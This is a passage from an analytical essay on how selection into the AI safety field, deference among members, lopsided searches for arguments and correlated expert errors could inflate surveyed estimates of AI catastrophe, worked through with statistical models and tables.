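A very small d can cause a large bias when the sample is a small part of the population. If one person in a thousand enters the field, a d of only 0.05 raises the field's average by about 1.6σ. Meng estimated a d of about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. With a d that small, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Similarly, surveying every member of a self-selected field would not remove any of the selection bias.

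*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a paper on COVID-19 surveys, explains that we can't calculate d from the sample alone, because d depends on how the people in the sample differ from people whose values nobody recorded.

Economists have a standard method for this problem, which James Heckman developed in the 1970s. In the classic example, researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. Women with little education may take jobs mainly when they expect to be paid well, so the wages of those who work overstate what such women could typically earn. Heckman's method jointly models who works and what they earn, and estimates the equivalent of rσλ.

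According to *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021), the method is convincing only if researchers have a variable that affects who enters but does not directly affect the outcome. For AI safety, that variable might be whether someone lives near one of the few cities with many safety jobs. If 20% of suitable people near those cities entered the field but only 5% of those elsewhere did, the values of λ would be 1.40 and 2.06. If the members from elsewhere had estimates 0.6 higher on average, rσ would be about 0.9, and the bias would be about 1.3 for members near the cities and 1.9 for the others. But people near those cities probably also hear more about the danger, which would affect their estimates directly.

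The correction can fail even when the data meet its bell-curve assumption. In *Theory Testing in a World of Constrained Research Design*, Stolzenberg and Relles (1990) ran 14,400 analyses of simulated data that met the assumption but had small samples and many missing outcomes. The correction often made estimates worse. A study of AI safety researchers would also have a small sample and many missing outcomes, because the field is small and drawn from a much larger population.

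When no suitable variable exists, Cook and colleagues recommend trying several plausible values of r to see how much the answer changes. For the safety leaders, we can borrow a σ of 2.4 from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and assume that the leaders are the 1% most inclined to enter. If their median is also close to their mean in log-odds, the population's centre would be:

| r | Bias in log-odds | Population's centre |
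|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.3% |

The researchers' median was 5%, so an r of about 0.3 would be enough to explain the whole gap between them and the leaders. A correlation that modest seems plausible for a career choice. But greater knowledge or a common reading list could also explain the gap, and the two surveys asked different questions.

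The leaders' narrow spread is harder to explain this way. Under imperfect selection, the variance among entrants is

σ²(1 − r²λ(λ − a))

where a is the cut-off in standard deviations. With r at 0.3 and 1% entry, this lowers the standard deviation by only 4%, from 2.4 to 2.3. The leaders' standard deviation was about 1.3. They may simply have answered more carefully than a typical researcher filling in a long questionnaire, or the organisers may have invited people with similar views. Another possibility is that the leaders have moved towards each other since they entered the field.

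### When members come to agree

People who work together often adjust their views towards their colleagues'. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, describes often talking with highly involved effective altruists who still defer to others on major topics they haven't personally investigated, such as which problem to work on. Deferring can be reasonable, since nobody has time to become an expert in everything, but it hides the evidence of selection.

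In the first table's top row, σ is 1.5 and entry is 10%. The field's estimates centre on 42%, and the population's on 5%. If every member of the field moved halfway from their own estimate to the field's average, the spread would halve but the average would stay the same.

When 10% enter, the standard deviation among entrants is 0.41σ, so a reader who knows that share can estimate σ by dividing the members' standard deviation by 0.41. If the members have already converged, the estimate is 0.75, which makes the correction half the right size.

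| | Field's centre | Spread among members | σ the reader infers | Centre after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At entry | 42% | 0.62 | 1.5 | 5% |
| After moving halfway | 42% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 16% |
| After reaching full agreement | 42% | 0 | 0 | 42% |

The bottom row looks like the case in which selection can't cause any bias, because everyone has the same estimate. But selection acted on the spread at entry, and members removed that spread only afterwards. Write ē for the entrants' average private part at entry. After moving halfway, a member's estimate is

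θ + c + ē + ½(e − ē)

Every member's estimate now includes the term ē. Error that was private when it entered the field is now shared by the group, and a survey of members alone can't separate it from θ or c.

The effect on the safety leaders' numbers could be large. If they were the most worried half of a population and had since moved halfway to their average, the correct σ would be about 4.4 instead of 2.2, and the population's centre would be about 1.3% instead of 7%.

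The result depends on whom the members listen to. If they had moved halfway towards the average of the whole population, including everyone who stayed out, both the spread and the selection bias would have halved, and a correction based on the new spread would be exactly right. But people in a field probably hear more from each other than from those who never joined it.

### First impressions and earlier records

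Surveys could ask people to leave deference out of their estimates. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe, though you may still consider their reasons. An all-things-considered belief also takes account of who believes what and how trustworthy they seem. Someone might find the arguments for AI catastrophe fairly weak and have an independent impression of 5%, but hold an all-things-considered belief of 20% because several colleagues they respect are much more worried.

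EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a 2008 comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others". According to EA Forum, the distinction got little use until about 2017, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote several posts applying it. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis independently distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

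Suppose a survey asked for both impressions and all-things-considered beliefs. If the beliefs were much closer together than the impressions, that would suggest members had converged by deferring, and the spread of the impressions would be a better guide to σ at entry. Most surveys ask for a single probability without specifying which kind, so some respondents may give one and some the other.

Impressions would only partly solve the problem. A member who has heard colleagues' arguments for years may have adopted them, and by Aird's definition those arguments belong in the impression. People may also struggle to reconstruct what they would think without their colleagues' influence. Someone who has never studied the question can report only a poorly informed impression. In the comments on *Independent impressions*, one person argued that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form well-informed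 impressions on every topic that matters to their career. But to measure the spread, a survey would need well-informed impressions from only a random sample of members.

Estimates recorded before anybody enters the field would be better evidence. Suppose a university asks 5,000 computer science students for their estimates, and ten years later 50 of them work in AI safety. The students' original estimates averaged −2.9 in log-odds, and those of the future safety workers averaged −1.5. Selection on those early views therefore raised the field's average by 1.4. This calculation doesn't require assuming a bell curve or guessing r. If the 50 now average −1.0 and the other students haven't changed, the remaining 0.5 of the gap between the two groups arose later, from whatever the safety workers learned or absorbed from each other.

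Organisations that run AI safety fellowships could collect such data sooner by asking applicants for an estimate and later checking who took a job in the field. They would need to guarantee that the people choosing the fellows would never see the answers, or some applicants would write what they thought a safety organisation wanted to read. Applicants have also already selected themselves by applying, so comparing them would miss the part of the bias that arose before they applied.

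## Can selection distort the shared part too?

Any correction for selection into the field adjusts for who entered and takes the shared part, θ + c, as fixed. The central result likewise covers only the selection of people. But people also choose which arguments to look for, when to stop reading and which dangers to study. Those choices can affect c, so a field's average could be far too high even if the field recruited its members by lottery.

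### Arguments that nobody looked for

The forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of how the arguments for them came about. A small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for danger, and he thinks no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million will usually work on something else rather than write what might have been the best rebuttal.

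Suppose there are ten sound arguments that AI is dangerous and ten that it is safe, and each shifts the log-odds by 0.3. Someone who starts at 5% and knows all 20 would stay at 5%. Now suppose people have found nine of the arguments for danger but only five of those for safety. A reader who weighs every known argument correctly, but makes no allowance for the unknown ones, adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the log-odds and ends up at 15%. Every such reader makes the same shift, so the 1.2 belongs in c. It is an error because anyone could, in principle, have worked out the missing arguments from evidence that everybody already had.

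Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, thinks such effects are real but minor. People have argued about AI risk for decades, so a reader may need only a few more minutes on Google to find the main counterarguments. He adds that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for their 1,000th argument than when they are looking for their tenth.

A simple model shows when this reply works. Suppose each side finds a share 1 − e^(−h) of its ten arguments, where h is the effort it has made. With an effort of 1, a side finds 63% of them, and each further unit of effort adds fewer new ones. In every row below, the danger side has worked ten times as hard as the other side, and the correct answer is 5%.

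| Effort for safety, for danger | Safety arguments found | Danger arguments found | Shared error | Honest reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 | 10% | 63% | +1.61 | 21% |
| 1, 10 | 63% | Nearly all | +1.10 | 14% |
| 3, 30 | 95% | Nearly all | +0.15 | 6% |

Bensinger's reply holds in the bottom row, where both sides have nearly run out of arguments. But the model assumes that every argument is equally easy to find, and a search engine can only return arguments someone has already made. If the best case for safety would take years of full-time work to develop, a few minutes of searching won't find it. Bensinger thinks people may have put more total effort into arguing against the danger, but describes that effort as shallower, more like winning an argument at the water cooler than working on the problem full-time.

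Many counterarguments are easy to find. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists selected objections under each argument. One argument is that AI could let some people bring about a future most others would find catastrophic. An objection is that this applies to anything that gives people more power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will be bad, and that the systems will take control. For example, an AI system's values might differ from ours no more than people's values differ from each other. Grace also points out that a similar argument would make large corporations an existential threat. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

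Grace described the list as arguments that came to mind, not as a review of the literature. That one person could produce so many objections this way may mean that objections are easy to come by, as Bensinger says, or that people have neglected that side of the debate, as Sempere says. Which explanation is better depends on how well the objections hold up to criticism. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, went through them point by point the same year, and argued that existing work had already dealt with them or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk would avoid them. Their reply might mean that the objections were weak, or that the danger side had more people ready to write replies.

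Sempere replied to Bensinger that MIRI paid someone to communicate its research, while there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to pay someone to do the same for the other side. Bensinger pointed to a list he had written of reasons to worry less, but another participant thought one post counted for little beside everything else MIRI had published. Bensinger's more convincing answer is that arguing for something a lot is not in itself a reason to be discounted, since people who had correctly spotted a danger would also write about it a lot. He also thinks machine-learning researchers, a much larger group, have social and financial reasons to argue that their work is safe.

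Organised opposition to the AI safety community has since appeared. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the community in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of Mechanize. They write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in their conclusion, but people whose jobs depend on AI being dangerous also have an interest in the opposite one.

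One test of whether the stock of arguments is lopsided is whether new criticism still changes informed people's minds. It rarely would if the search for counterarguments were nearly complete. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalls that Grace and the economist Robin Hanson had written good critiques of the classic arguments more than a decade earlier. But many people in the community, including Garfinkel, had become more sceptical of those arguments only in the previous two or three years, partly, Garfinkel thinks, because of new criticism. So good counterarguments had been available for years, as Bensinger's reply predicts, but the community had not finished finding or absorbing them.

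AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that tested the effect of hearing only one side. About 570 members of the American public estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. When the argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

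Leaving out one side therefore seems to matter, though people saw the two versions in different rounds and only 40 saw the counterarguments. Many respondents may not have been weighing the content, since a control passage arguing only that AI might contribute substantially to music production ranked third for how compelling people found it. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might reverse the direction again. We can't learn from the poll which side has more good arguments left to find.

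A better test would be to pay able people with no strong view to work on the question for a year or two, randomly assigning them to look for arguments for danger or for safety. New readers would then see everything both teams had found, along with the existing arguments. If the new material lowered their estimates much more than it raised them, the existing arguments were probably lopsided. Each team would also need a chance to answer the other, so that neither had the last word by accident.

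### Readers who stop

People worried about AI sometimes answer sceptics by asking whether the sceptics have engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell explained why this can mislead, in an essay that *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length. People who hear a surprising claim listen to a first round of arguments. They lose interest if it seems weak and go on to a second round if it seems strong, and so on. Each person judges an argument's strength with some random error, so chance partly determines who stops listening and after which round.

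Suppose 1,000 people start on a case with five steps, and 70% of those who reach each step accept it. The rest stop reading.

| Step | Reach it | Reject it and stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 |

Only 168 people, or 17%, finish, and all of them accept the whole case. If "engaged" means having read all five steps, everyone who has engaged agrees, even though 83% of those who started rejected a step. Whichever step a sceptic rejects, the finishers can also point out that most people who reached it accepted it. Trammell thinks this makes believers feel extremely secure, whether or not the claim is true.

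Readers' private errors can raise the average estimate even if the arguments have no merit. Suppose all five arguments are worthless, but readers misjudge each one by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If only the 70% most impressed by each argument keep reading, they overrate it by 0.50 on average. Those who finish all five have therefore raised their log-odds by about 2.5, which moves their estimate from 5% to 39%. If a random sample of readers had read all five, their errors would have cancelled out and their average would still be 5%.

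The finishers' estimates still differ, but none of the finishers rejects a step, because everyone who did has left. Someone who surveyed only the finishers could easily mistake their agreement for the shared part, when much of it is private error that happened to be in the same direction.

The filter can also produce a real shared error. All 1,000 people examined the first step, and 300 objected to it. Only 240 saw the fifth step, and 72 objected, so far fewer people had a chance to notice a flaw there. Noosphere89 reports a related point by a writer called 1a3orn, that a movement with a weak early argument will face fewer objections to its later ones. 1a3orn compares this to scam emails whose implausible opening puts off everyone except the people likely to believe the rest. This can happen without the movement's members intending it. If nobody finds the flaw in the fifth step, everyone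 who later learns the case from those members learns the error too.

Agreement among engaged readers is better evidence when they did not decide for themselves whether to keep reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project came close to meeting this condition. Its sceptics show that long exposure doesn't always persuade people, but the institute had chosen them for their scepticism, so they can't show how a typical reader would react.

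The filter may also be weak in some groups. If most sceptical AI researchers had soon stopped thinking about the subject, AI Impacts' 2023 survey should have found a larger difference between those who had thought about it a lot and those who had thought about it little. Some researchers, though, may never have encountered the arguments, since many in Field's survey didn't recognise basic safety terms.

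Reading the sceptics' objections is another way to get round the filter. In the comments on the linked essay, Raemon describes becoming more worried over about four years, partly by reading critics such as Hanson and concluding that they had not addressed the main points. Raemon's account is better evidence than a count of who agrees, because it concerns the quality of the objections. Noosphere89 replied that the filter still limits how much anyone can learn this way. I partly agree, because critics who gave up early may never have developed their objections.

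Researchers could also ask the people who dropped out where they stopped and why. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* describes interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted that general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, or who thought their movement overrated AI safety. Because the interviewer spoke only to sceptics, the results can't show what share of readers stop at each step. A study could measure that share by starting with a random sample and recording each person's first objection. It could then pay them to keep reading, to see whether the later arguments changed their minds.

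### Dangers that looked worst

A danger is more likely to get a research field, funding and surveys if people's shared estimate of it is high. Some shared estimates are high because the danger is great and others because everyone has made the same mistake, so the dangers that get this attention should tend to be overestimated.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed.

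Suppose ten dangers each have a true signal of 5%, and the shared errors in people's estimates are independent across dangers, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The highest of the ten errors averages 1.54, so the most alarming danger appears to have a signal of about 20%. In the earlier calculations the shared error, c, was the same for every danger. Here it varies, so it affects which danger a research field forms around.

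If the errors for different dangers are correlated, the √(1 − ρ) rule for choosing among people also applies to choosing among dangers, where ρ is the correlation between dangers. At a correlation of 0.5, the most alarming danger looks like 14%, and at 0.9 it looks like 8%. These figures average out any mistake common to all ten dangers. A questionnaire format that inflates every small probability would make all ten look worse but have little effect on which one looked worst.

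Real dangers aren't equally likely, which weakens the optimizer's curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the person picks the best option 92% of the time. So AI could be the greatest of the dangers people have considered and still have an inflated estimate.

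The usual remedy is to pull extreme estimates towards their group's average. According to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a group. In the simplest version, an estimate's distance from the group average is multiplied by τ²/(τ² + κ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true signals and κ that of the shared errors. If both are 1 and the group centres on 5%, a danger estimated at 20% should come down to about 10%.

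This adjustment depends on κ, while the correction for who joined the field depends on σ. So someone who suspects that everyone has accepted a bad argument has a reason to lower the estimate, but that reason is unrelated to worried people taking safety jobs.

One could reply that nobody picked AI risk from a list because it had the highest number. Bensinger says MIRI was founded to bring about human-level AI as fast as possible, and that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw the danger only after examining that plan more closely. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism about technology and withdrew once MIRI became too gloomy. On this account, the founders were already interested in AI before they became worried about it.

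The reply weakens the argument. If a danger's estimate has a correlation of only 0.5 with whatever attracts people to it, the bias halves, and the most attractive of the ten dangers looks like 10% instead of 20%. But people other than the founders also chose among dangers. Bensinger also says that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute looked at several subjects and decided that some, such as asteroids and nuclear fusion, were not very important. Donors, journalists and new recruits have made similar choices since, and if they had all thought a danger negligible, there would hardly be a field to survey.

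A high and uncertain estimate also needs some downward adjustment however people came to the subject, because a large positive error is one reason an estimate can be high. It is hard to decide which family AI belongs to. Grace mentions the "population bomb", a fear that had a compelling abstract argument but did not turn out as predicted. If AI belongs with past fears like that one, a high estimate should come down a lot. Someone who thinks a more intelligent competitor is unlike anything humanity has faced would set τ much higher and adjust much less.

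### Why correcting for who joined doesn't help

Suppose a field forms around the danger that looked like 20%, and it recruits the most worried 10% of the population. With σ at 1.5, the field's estimates centre on 77%. A reader who knows the exact selection bias subtracts 2.63 from the log-odds and gets back to 20%. That is still too high, because the whole population had overestimated a true signal of 5%.

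For the same reason, the correction doesn't remove the effect of a lopsided stock of arguments, as long as the people who stayed out of the field had read the same arguments. If they hadn't, the missing counterarguments would make the field's estimates differ from everyone else's, but a survey couldn't show whether the difference came from those missing counterarguments or from expertise.

Trammell's filter selects people by their private errors, so a correction that counted everyone who started reading could in principle remove the filter's direct effect. But people who dismiss a sceptic for not having engaged with the arguments are in effect counting only those who finished. In the example with five worthless arguments, even a perfect correction based on that population would lower the field's average only to 39%.

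## How many independent opinions is a crowd of experts worth?

Like correcting for selection, asking more experts can't remove a shared error, because averaging cancels only private errors. The value of a large crowd therefore depends much more on how correlated its members' errors are than on how many members it has.

### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n experts each miss the true signal by c + e, where c is the same for all of them and their private parts are unrelated. Their average misses by c plus the average of the n private parts. The private parts add up to something with a variance of nσ², and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the average's error is therefore

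κ² + σ²/n

If κ is 0, a hundred experts together have a typical error one-tenth the size of a single expert's. If κ is above 0, adding more experts cannot bring the typical error below κ.

One expert's total error variance is T² = κ² + σ², and the shared error accounts for a proportion ρ of it. In those terms, the variance of the average's error is

T² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m independent experts, each with the same total error, would have a variance of T²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

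m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, with upper limits that "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, described the information an extra correlated expert adds as "usually very little". Survey statisticians already had the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ, called the design effect, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish in 1965.

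The table applies the formula to a panel of ten, to the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 and to the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The values of ρ are illustrative.

| ρ | 10 experts | 59 experts | 2,778 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 2,778 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

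If ρ is 0.5, each survey is worth about two independent opinions. Even if ρ is 0.05, which most people would call a weak correlation, the 2,778 researchers are worth only 20.

A more sophisticated average would not overcome the limit. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, notes that when all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, the simple average is already the best weighting. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) combines probabilities differently, but the combined signal from many such experts approaches the same limit, 1/ρ times the signal from one.

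Standard errors leave out any error the experts share, because shared error doesn't affect the spread of their answers. The safety leaders' answers have a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds, and dividing by √59 gives a standard error of 0.17. Around their median of 25%, that is about 3 percentage points either way. This figure estimates how much the average would change if the organisers surveyed another 59 people from the same pool.

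If a reader also sets κ at 1.3, ρ is 0.5 and the typical error is 1.31 instead of 0.17. The range within one standard deviation of 25% is then 8% to 55%, before any allowance for selection. The number of independent opinions in the survey depends on the κ a reader chooses. The 59 leaders count as about seven independent opinions if κ is 0.5, and 1.4 if it is 2.

A crowd can be accurate even if its effective number is low. Astronomers who predict the time of an eclipse may all use the same equations, so their tiny errors may be almost perfectly correlated. A second astronomer's prediction adds almost nothing, but only because the first was nearly right. The effective number compares a crowd with one of its own members, so it has to be read alongside κ.

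Published correlations between experts can't be used directly in the formula either. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between the experts' estimates, but the formula needs correlations between their errors. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would have perfectly correlated estimates and no errors.

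Broomell and Budescu's model helps explain where dependence comes from. In the model, each opinion is a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus noise. The correlation between the pieces of evidence is especially important. Suppose one expert looks only at how well AI systems write software and another only at how well they do mathematics. If the same advances drive both abilities, the two experts' opinions will be correlated even if they have never met or read each other's work.

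### Selection makes insiders more alike

Selection into a field makes its members' errors more correlated without changing the shared error. With a fixed number of places and 10% entry, κ stays the same while the variance of the private parts falls to 0.169σ². The correlation between two entrants' errors is therefore

κ²/(κ² + 0.169σ²)

The simple model assumes a bell curve and entry based on estimates alone. In this model, if ρ is 0.5 in the population, κ² equals σ² and the correlation inside the field is about 0.86. However many members the field has, they are worth at most about 1.2 independent opinions, down from 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

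| ρ in the population | Half enter | 10% enter | 1% enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In this example, a field's members agree more closely with each other than with outsiders because the people who disagreed with them never joined. They share exactly as much reasoning with each other as with outsiders, though someone who saw only how closely they agree could wrongly conclude that they had all adopted the same reasoning.

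The table also assumes that the selection bias is known. If a reader is unsure how selective the field is, that uncertainty adds another error shared by all its members, which raises the correlation further. If the field instead admits anyone above a fixed level of worry, much of the shared error shows up in the field's size, so its members' errors are less correlated than in the table.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, which show how hard it is to judge from the outside how much reasoning experts share. "Not enough independent thought" was among the more common mistakes the experts saw in their own movement, yet the interviewer heard more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

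The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, so the field as a whole may be less divided. All 17 interviewees were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. If that belief rests on a mistake, they could all have made it, even if they disagree about the details.

### When people see each other's answers

Experts' errors can also become more correlated after they join a field, as they listen to each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a mild version of this with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students made five consecutive estimates for each of six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006.

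For two of the questions, the students learned nothing about each other's answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everybody's estimates. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also pushed the truth towards the edge of the group's range. They scored each group from 0 to 6, where 6 means that half the estimates were too high and half too low, and 0 means that the truth lay outside the range. Groups whose members saw each other's answers scored about one point lower, but their members became more confident.

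Before the students saw anyone else's answer, their typical estimate was already too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average.) Because nearly everyone shared this error, the students couldn't discover it by exchanging numbers.

The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the typical estimate was too low on these questions and the enormous guesses pulled the displayed average up, so students who moved towards the average also moved towards the truth. They add that other questions might give a different result.

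The students may still have been right to listen to one another. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. The variance fell a lot and the group's error hardly changed, so the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Each student's answer now contained some of what the others knew, so a single answer was a better guide than before, but a second one added less information.

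Other experiments have found benefits for the group. In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2020) had 2,037 finance professionals predict the prices of shares, oil and gold over seven rounds, before and after seeing other people's predictions. Predictions that relied more on other people were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. These predictions were more accurate in the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, though that is only one round. In the geopolitical tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed, forecasters who worked in teams also had less bias. Those teams could exchange reasons, while the Zurich students saw only numbers.

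Who listens to whom also matters. In an example from Fernandes, three experts start with estimates of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. If the other two talk only to the expert who said 5, and everyone reports the average of their own estimate and those they have heard, the reports are 3, 3 and 4, and their average rises to 3.33. If the other two had instead talked only to the expert who said 1, the average would have fallen to 2.67. Nobody is biased in either case, but the private error of the expert both others talk to counts for more than anyone else's.

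The effect is larger in a larger group. Suppose 58 members of a field each average their own estimate with that of one central figure, who in turn averages all 59. The central figure's original estimate then makes up 49% of the field's average. Even if all 59 private errors were independent at first, the field's average would contain as much private noise as an average of four independent estimates. Fernandes found that, among sparsely connected networks, those with one central person lose the most accuracy and those in which everyone has the same number of contacts lose the least. AI safety might be close to a network with one central person if everyone's knowledge comes from the same ten or so people, as the forum writer quoted earlier suspected about dates for powerful AI.

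### When does a crowd beat one of its members?

Even a crowd with a large shared error usually does better than one of its members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgements has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of a member picked at random. When the true answer is a fixed number, this happens if

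(crowd's bias)² + crowd's variance ≤ average of (member's bias)² + member's variance

where the right-hand side averages over the members, according to each one's chance of being picked. Bias is the average error someone would make if they could answer repeatedly, and variance measures how much their answers would vary.

In the model of experts' estimates, a simple average always passes this test because it has the same shared error as a random member and less private noise. But the improvement may be very small. Suppose σ is 1.5, there is no shared error and the most worried 10% of a population enter the field. A random member misses the true signal by about 2.70 in log-odds, and the average of a large field misses by 2.63. The field is a wise crowd by this definition, although it centres on 42% when the evidence supports 5%.

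Davis-Stober and colleagues found a real example in a sports betting experiment by Simmons and colleagues, who had tried to bias the bettors by varying the information they received. The individuals and the crowd both made biased predictions, but the crowd still beat the typical individual. More generally, Davis-Stober and colleagues found that averaging is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, unless people can identify that member with certainty.

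They also found that a crowd outperforms its members most when their judgements are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. The best person to add is therefore someone who differs as much as possible from the existing members, and that person is sometimes worth adding even if less skilled.

In the model, adding an outsider can help much more than adding another insider. If 59 insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and selection is set aside, adding a sixtieth insider reduces the average's typical error by about 0.01%. Adding an outsider whose error is as large as any insider's but unrelated to theirs reduces the typical error by 19% under the best weighting, which gives the outsider 34% of the weight. A plain average of all 60 gives the outsider only a sixtieth of the weight, and the error falls by less than 2%.

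Such an outsider would be hard to find. Anyone who knows enough about AI to make a useful estimate has probably read some of what the insiders have read, and a sceptic may share errors with other sceptics. A survey organiser would also have to justify giving one person so much weight, which is difficult when nobody knows the correlations.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study how to combine information when the correlations are completely unknown. In their example, a health agency must decide who gets a treatment that helps people with Covid and harms people with flu. It knows how often each disease causes a cough and how often each causes a fever, but not how often the two occur together. To do as well as possible under the worst possible correlation, the agency should use whichever symptom is more useful alone and ignore the other.

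The result from de Oliveira and colleagues seems to contradict the advice to average, but it prepares for the worst-case correlation between sources and assumes that people know how reliable each source is. Nobody knows which expert's estimate of AI catastrophe is the most reliable, so nobody can choose the best one to rely on.

### Does a believer who follows others count?

Philosophers have debated the same problem by asking whether a second expert's agreement should make a layperson more confident. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers gives a layperson no more reason to accept a claim than the guru's word alone.

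Goldman's proof uses the rule that evidence multiplies the odds. If Priya endorses a claim 80% of the time when it's true and 20% of the time when it's false, her endorsement multiplies the odds that it's true by 4. If Tom then endorses it too, his agreement raises the odds further only if he is more likely to agree with Priya when the claim is true than when it's false. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes the claim started with an even chance of being true.

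| How Tom decides | Agrees with Priya if the claim is true | Agrees if it's false | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies her | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies her 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Checks her reasons and catches half her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| Investigates separately | 80% | 20% | 94% |

If Tom copies Priya only 80% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the truth, his agreement still adds nothing. But Goldman allows that someone who learns a claim from another expert can add real support by looking for objections that expert never considered and finding that they fail. He thinks a layperson may often be justified in expecting scientists to criticise each other in this way.

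Coady replies that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. The arithmetic is sound for an expert who perfectly copies another, but real experts rarely do, which leaves room for Coady's objection.

Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent opinions usually do add support. For example, Chad might copy Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checked her working first, his agreement is evidence that the working is sound. If he only considered whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement is evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and we can ignore his answer for that reason without any special rule about dependence.

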